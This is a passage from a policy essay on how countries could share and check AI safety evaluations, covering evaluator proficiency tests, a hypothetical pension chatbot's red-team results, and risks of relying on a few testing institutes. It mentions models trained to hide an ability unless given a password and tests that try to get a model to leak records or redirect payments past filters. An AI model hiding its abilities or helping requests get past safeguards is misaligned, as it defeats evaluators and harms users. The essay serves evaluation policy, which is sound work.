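Access is probably the biggest difference. A chemical company pays for safety studies because it can't sell a regulated product without them, and members of the chemical weapons treaty have agreed to let inspectors in. Most states have no comparable power over AI developers, so adopting every OECD rule on inspecting laboratories would not by itself give them models to test.

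Many of the mechanisms for accepting test results from other countries would still work. Countries could accept one another's data while making their own decisions about risk, inspect one another's institutes, list which tests each institute is competent to run, and let new countries join in stages.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

A model with downloadable weights makes a good test sample because organisers can send every laboratory an identical copy that doesn't degrade in transit. A small model would also run on hardware that a university could afford, and nobody would need the developer's permission beyond the model's licence.

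The simplest version would resemble the Network's 2024 pilot. Every laboratory runs the same benchmark on the same model and submits its score before seeing the others. Organisers of ordinary proficiency tests often convert each result to a z-score:

z = (x − X) / s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and s is the spread that the organisers consider reasonable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for an investigation.

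Suppose the organisers of the pilot had set X at 96% and s at 1 point for the school maths problems. The American result of 96.4% would have had a z-score of 0.4, the British 94.8% a z-score of −1.2, and Singapore's 89.9% a z-score of −6.1. Singapore's institute would then have known to look for a fault even if nobody had shared any code. Its corrected result of 96.2% would have passed easily.

This method's weakness is that X normally comes from other laboratories. If all the laboratories used the same faulty software, their results would agree and they would all pass.

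The organisers could avoid this by using tests with known answers, as the OPCW does. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The organisers would know the password, so they could measure the full ability before sending the model to laboratories. If the model solves 70% of a set of problems with the password and a laboratory reports 30% without it, the laboratory's elicitation has missed most of the ability. The organisers could also send a second model that never had the ability, to identify laboratories that claim too much.

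The test could also check marking and debugging. Each laboratory might mark 200 answers that several experts have already marked, and run a task with a deliberate mistake in it, such as a misnamed file. A laboratory would lose points if it reported that the model failed this task without noticing the mistake.

This test would still be imperfect. An ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to uncover than one hidden by accident during training. The organisers would need new models for each round, because participants would eventually share the passwords. A laboratory that did well with a small open model might also struggle with a frontier agent that can run for hours, so its certificate should name the kind of test it passed.

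The Network could open such a test to laboratories in any country without admitting new members or sharing anything dangerous. A university in Peru could then show that it is as good at certain evaluations as the institutes in London or Singapore, which it has no obvious way to do now.

### A foreign report on a chatbot for pensioners

Suppose Tanzania's pension authority plans to use a chatbot that can answer members' questions and change their payment details. Tanzania isn't in the Network, but the authority obtains a British report on the model inside the chatbot. The British testers gave the model simulated pension records and made 500 requests in English to get it to reveal somebody else's records or redirect a payment. With the developer's filters off, the model complied 200 times. With the filters on, it complied 10 times, or 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points.

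Before the authority relies on the 2%, it should check that the report meets Canada's minimum, including the model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. A foreign reader also needs to know:

- the dates of the test and the type of access
- the results with the filters on and off
- the languages, and who wrote and marked the requests
- how much effort the testers put into getting past the safeguards
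- the error rate of any LLM judge
- what the testers left out, and whether anyone independent has seen it
- whether the developer could change the text
- which later changes would make the result unreliable

The last item may be the most important. Three changes could each make the 2% wrong.

If the developer updates the model, the authority could repeat 100 of the English requests. If 9 succeed, the chatbot has almost certainly got worse. If 4 succeed, the authority can't tell, because a true rate of 2% would produce at least 4 successes about one time in seven. A check of this size would detect a collapse in the safeguards but could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

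Most of the pensioners will write in Kiswahili, and the British tested only English. The authority could translate the 100 requests and run each one in both languages. Suppose 12 succeed only in Kiswahili and 2 only in English. If the languages were equally safe, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, so the British figure is a poor guide for these users. If the British refuse to release their requests, the authority can write its own and make the same comparison.

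The supplier might also use a different filter from the developer's. In the British test, the filters stopped 190 (95%) of the 200 requests that the model would otherwise have carried out. If the supplier's filter stops only 80% of them, 40 will get through and the failure rate will be 8%. The authority can work this out only because the report includes the result with the filters off. Other changes can reduce the risk. For example, if the payment system requires a code from the pensioner's phone, most of the otherwise successful attempts to redirect money would fail.

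The authority can rely on a foreign finding of danger for longer than on a finding of safety. If British testers found that the model could write working attack code, the authority should assume that it still can after an update, until someone shows otherwise. A finding that the model was safe in English with certain filters applies to little beyond those conditions.

It would be sensible for the authority to accept the British results on cyberattacks and biology, which it couldn't reproduce, and to run its own 100 requests in Kiswahili before the launch and after every update. Running the requests takes a few days of work by Kiswahili speakers.

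### What Britain has offered

British ministers have talked in general terms about sharing what UK AISI has learned. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that "many other countries are extremely interested in working with us". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with. She also said Britain would publish best practice on evaluations in July, and the Network's guide came out that month.

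The three countries she named are all rich and already have a say in the Network. Britain's October agreement with Canada went further than her remarks, but it covers only those two governments. In her reported remarks, she offered no training places, money or test reports to countries such as Tanzania, which can use Britain's free software and published guidance like anyone else.

Britain's ability to share also depends on American companies and the US government. Reuters notes that five American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, and Kendall was careful to say that working with other countries would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back new models from UK AISI. Countries that relied on British reports would have had to wait as well.

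### The risk of relying on a few testers

Relying on foreign experts is normal. Many small countries, for example, approve medicines largely based on American or European reviews, and few people think each country should repeat the clinical trials. Without a British report on a model's ability to help with weapons, most states would realistically have none.

A single mistake, such as Singapore's first score in the pilot, could spread to every country that used the report. A second report from a different institute helps, but less so if both institutes tend to make the same mistakes. If each institute missed a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If half of each institute's misses came from a shared cause, such as the same faulty software or bad advice on prompting, both would miss it about 11% of the time. The Network encourages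 its members to use the same guide and tools, which makes results easier to compare but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

Countries that test models also have their own interests. The United States and Britain are home to leading developers, and either government might hesitate to publish a damaging report on a company it wants to succeed. Both governments also withhold some of their most serious findings. A country that receives only the reports others choose to send can't tell whether the absence of reported problems means that a model is safe.

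Some proposals would give the testing states even more influence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the Network could grow into an international AI agency that shares the benefits of AI and monitors compliance with safeguards. Countries that didn't comply could lose access to the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but a country could then lose its supply of computing power over a disputed test result.

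A country can partly protect itself by keeping a few people who can read a foreign report critically and repeat a few of its tests. It can also ask for reports from institutes in more than one country, ideally ones that developed their tests separately. Countries that share these people through a regional body will more easily notice when two foreign reports disagree, and can ask why.

The OECD's system also gives countries in a weak position a way to advance. India and South Africa began by accepting other countries' chemical data. Later, other countries had to accept theirs, and both gained a part in running the system. The Network has not published a similar route for a state that starts by reading British reports and eventually wants other countries to accept its own test results.
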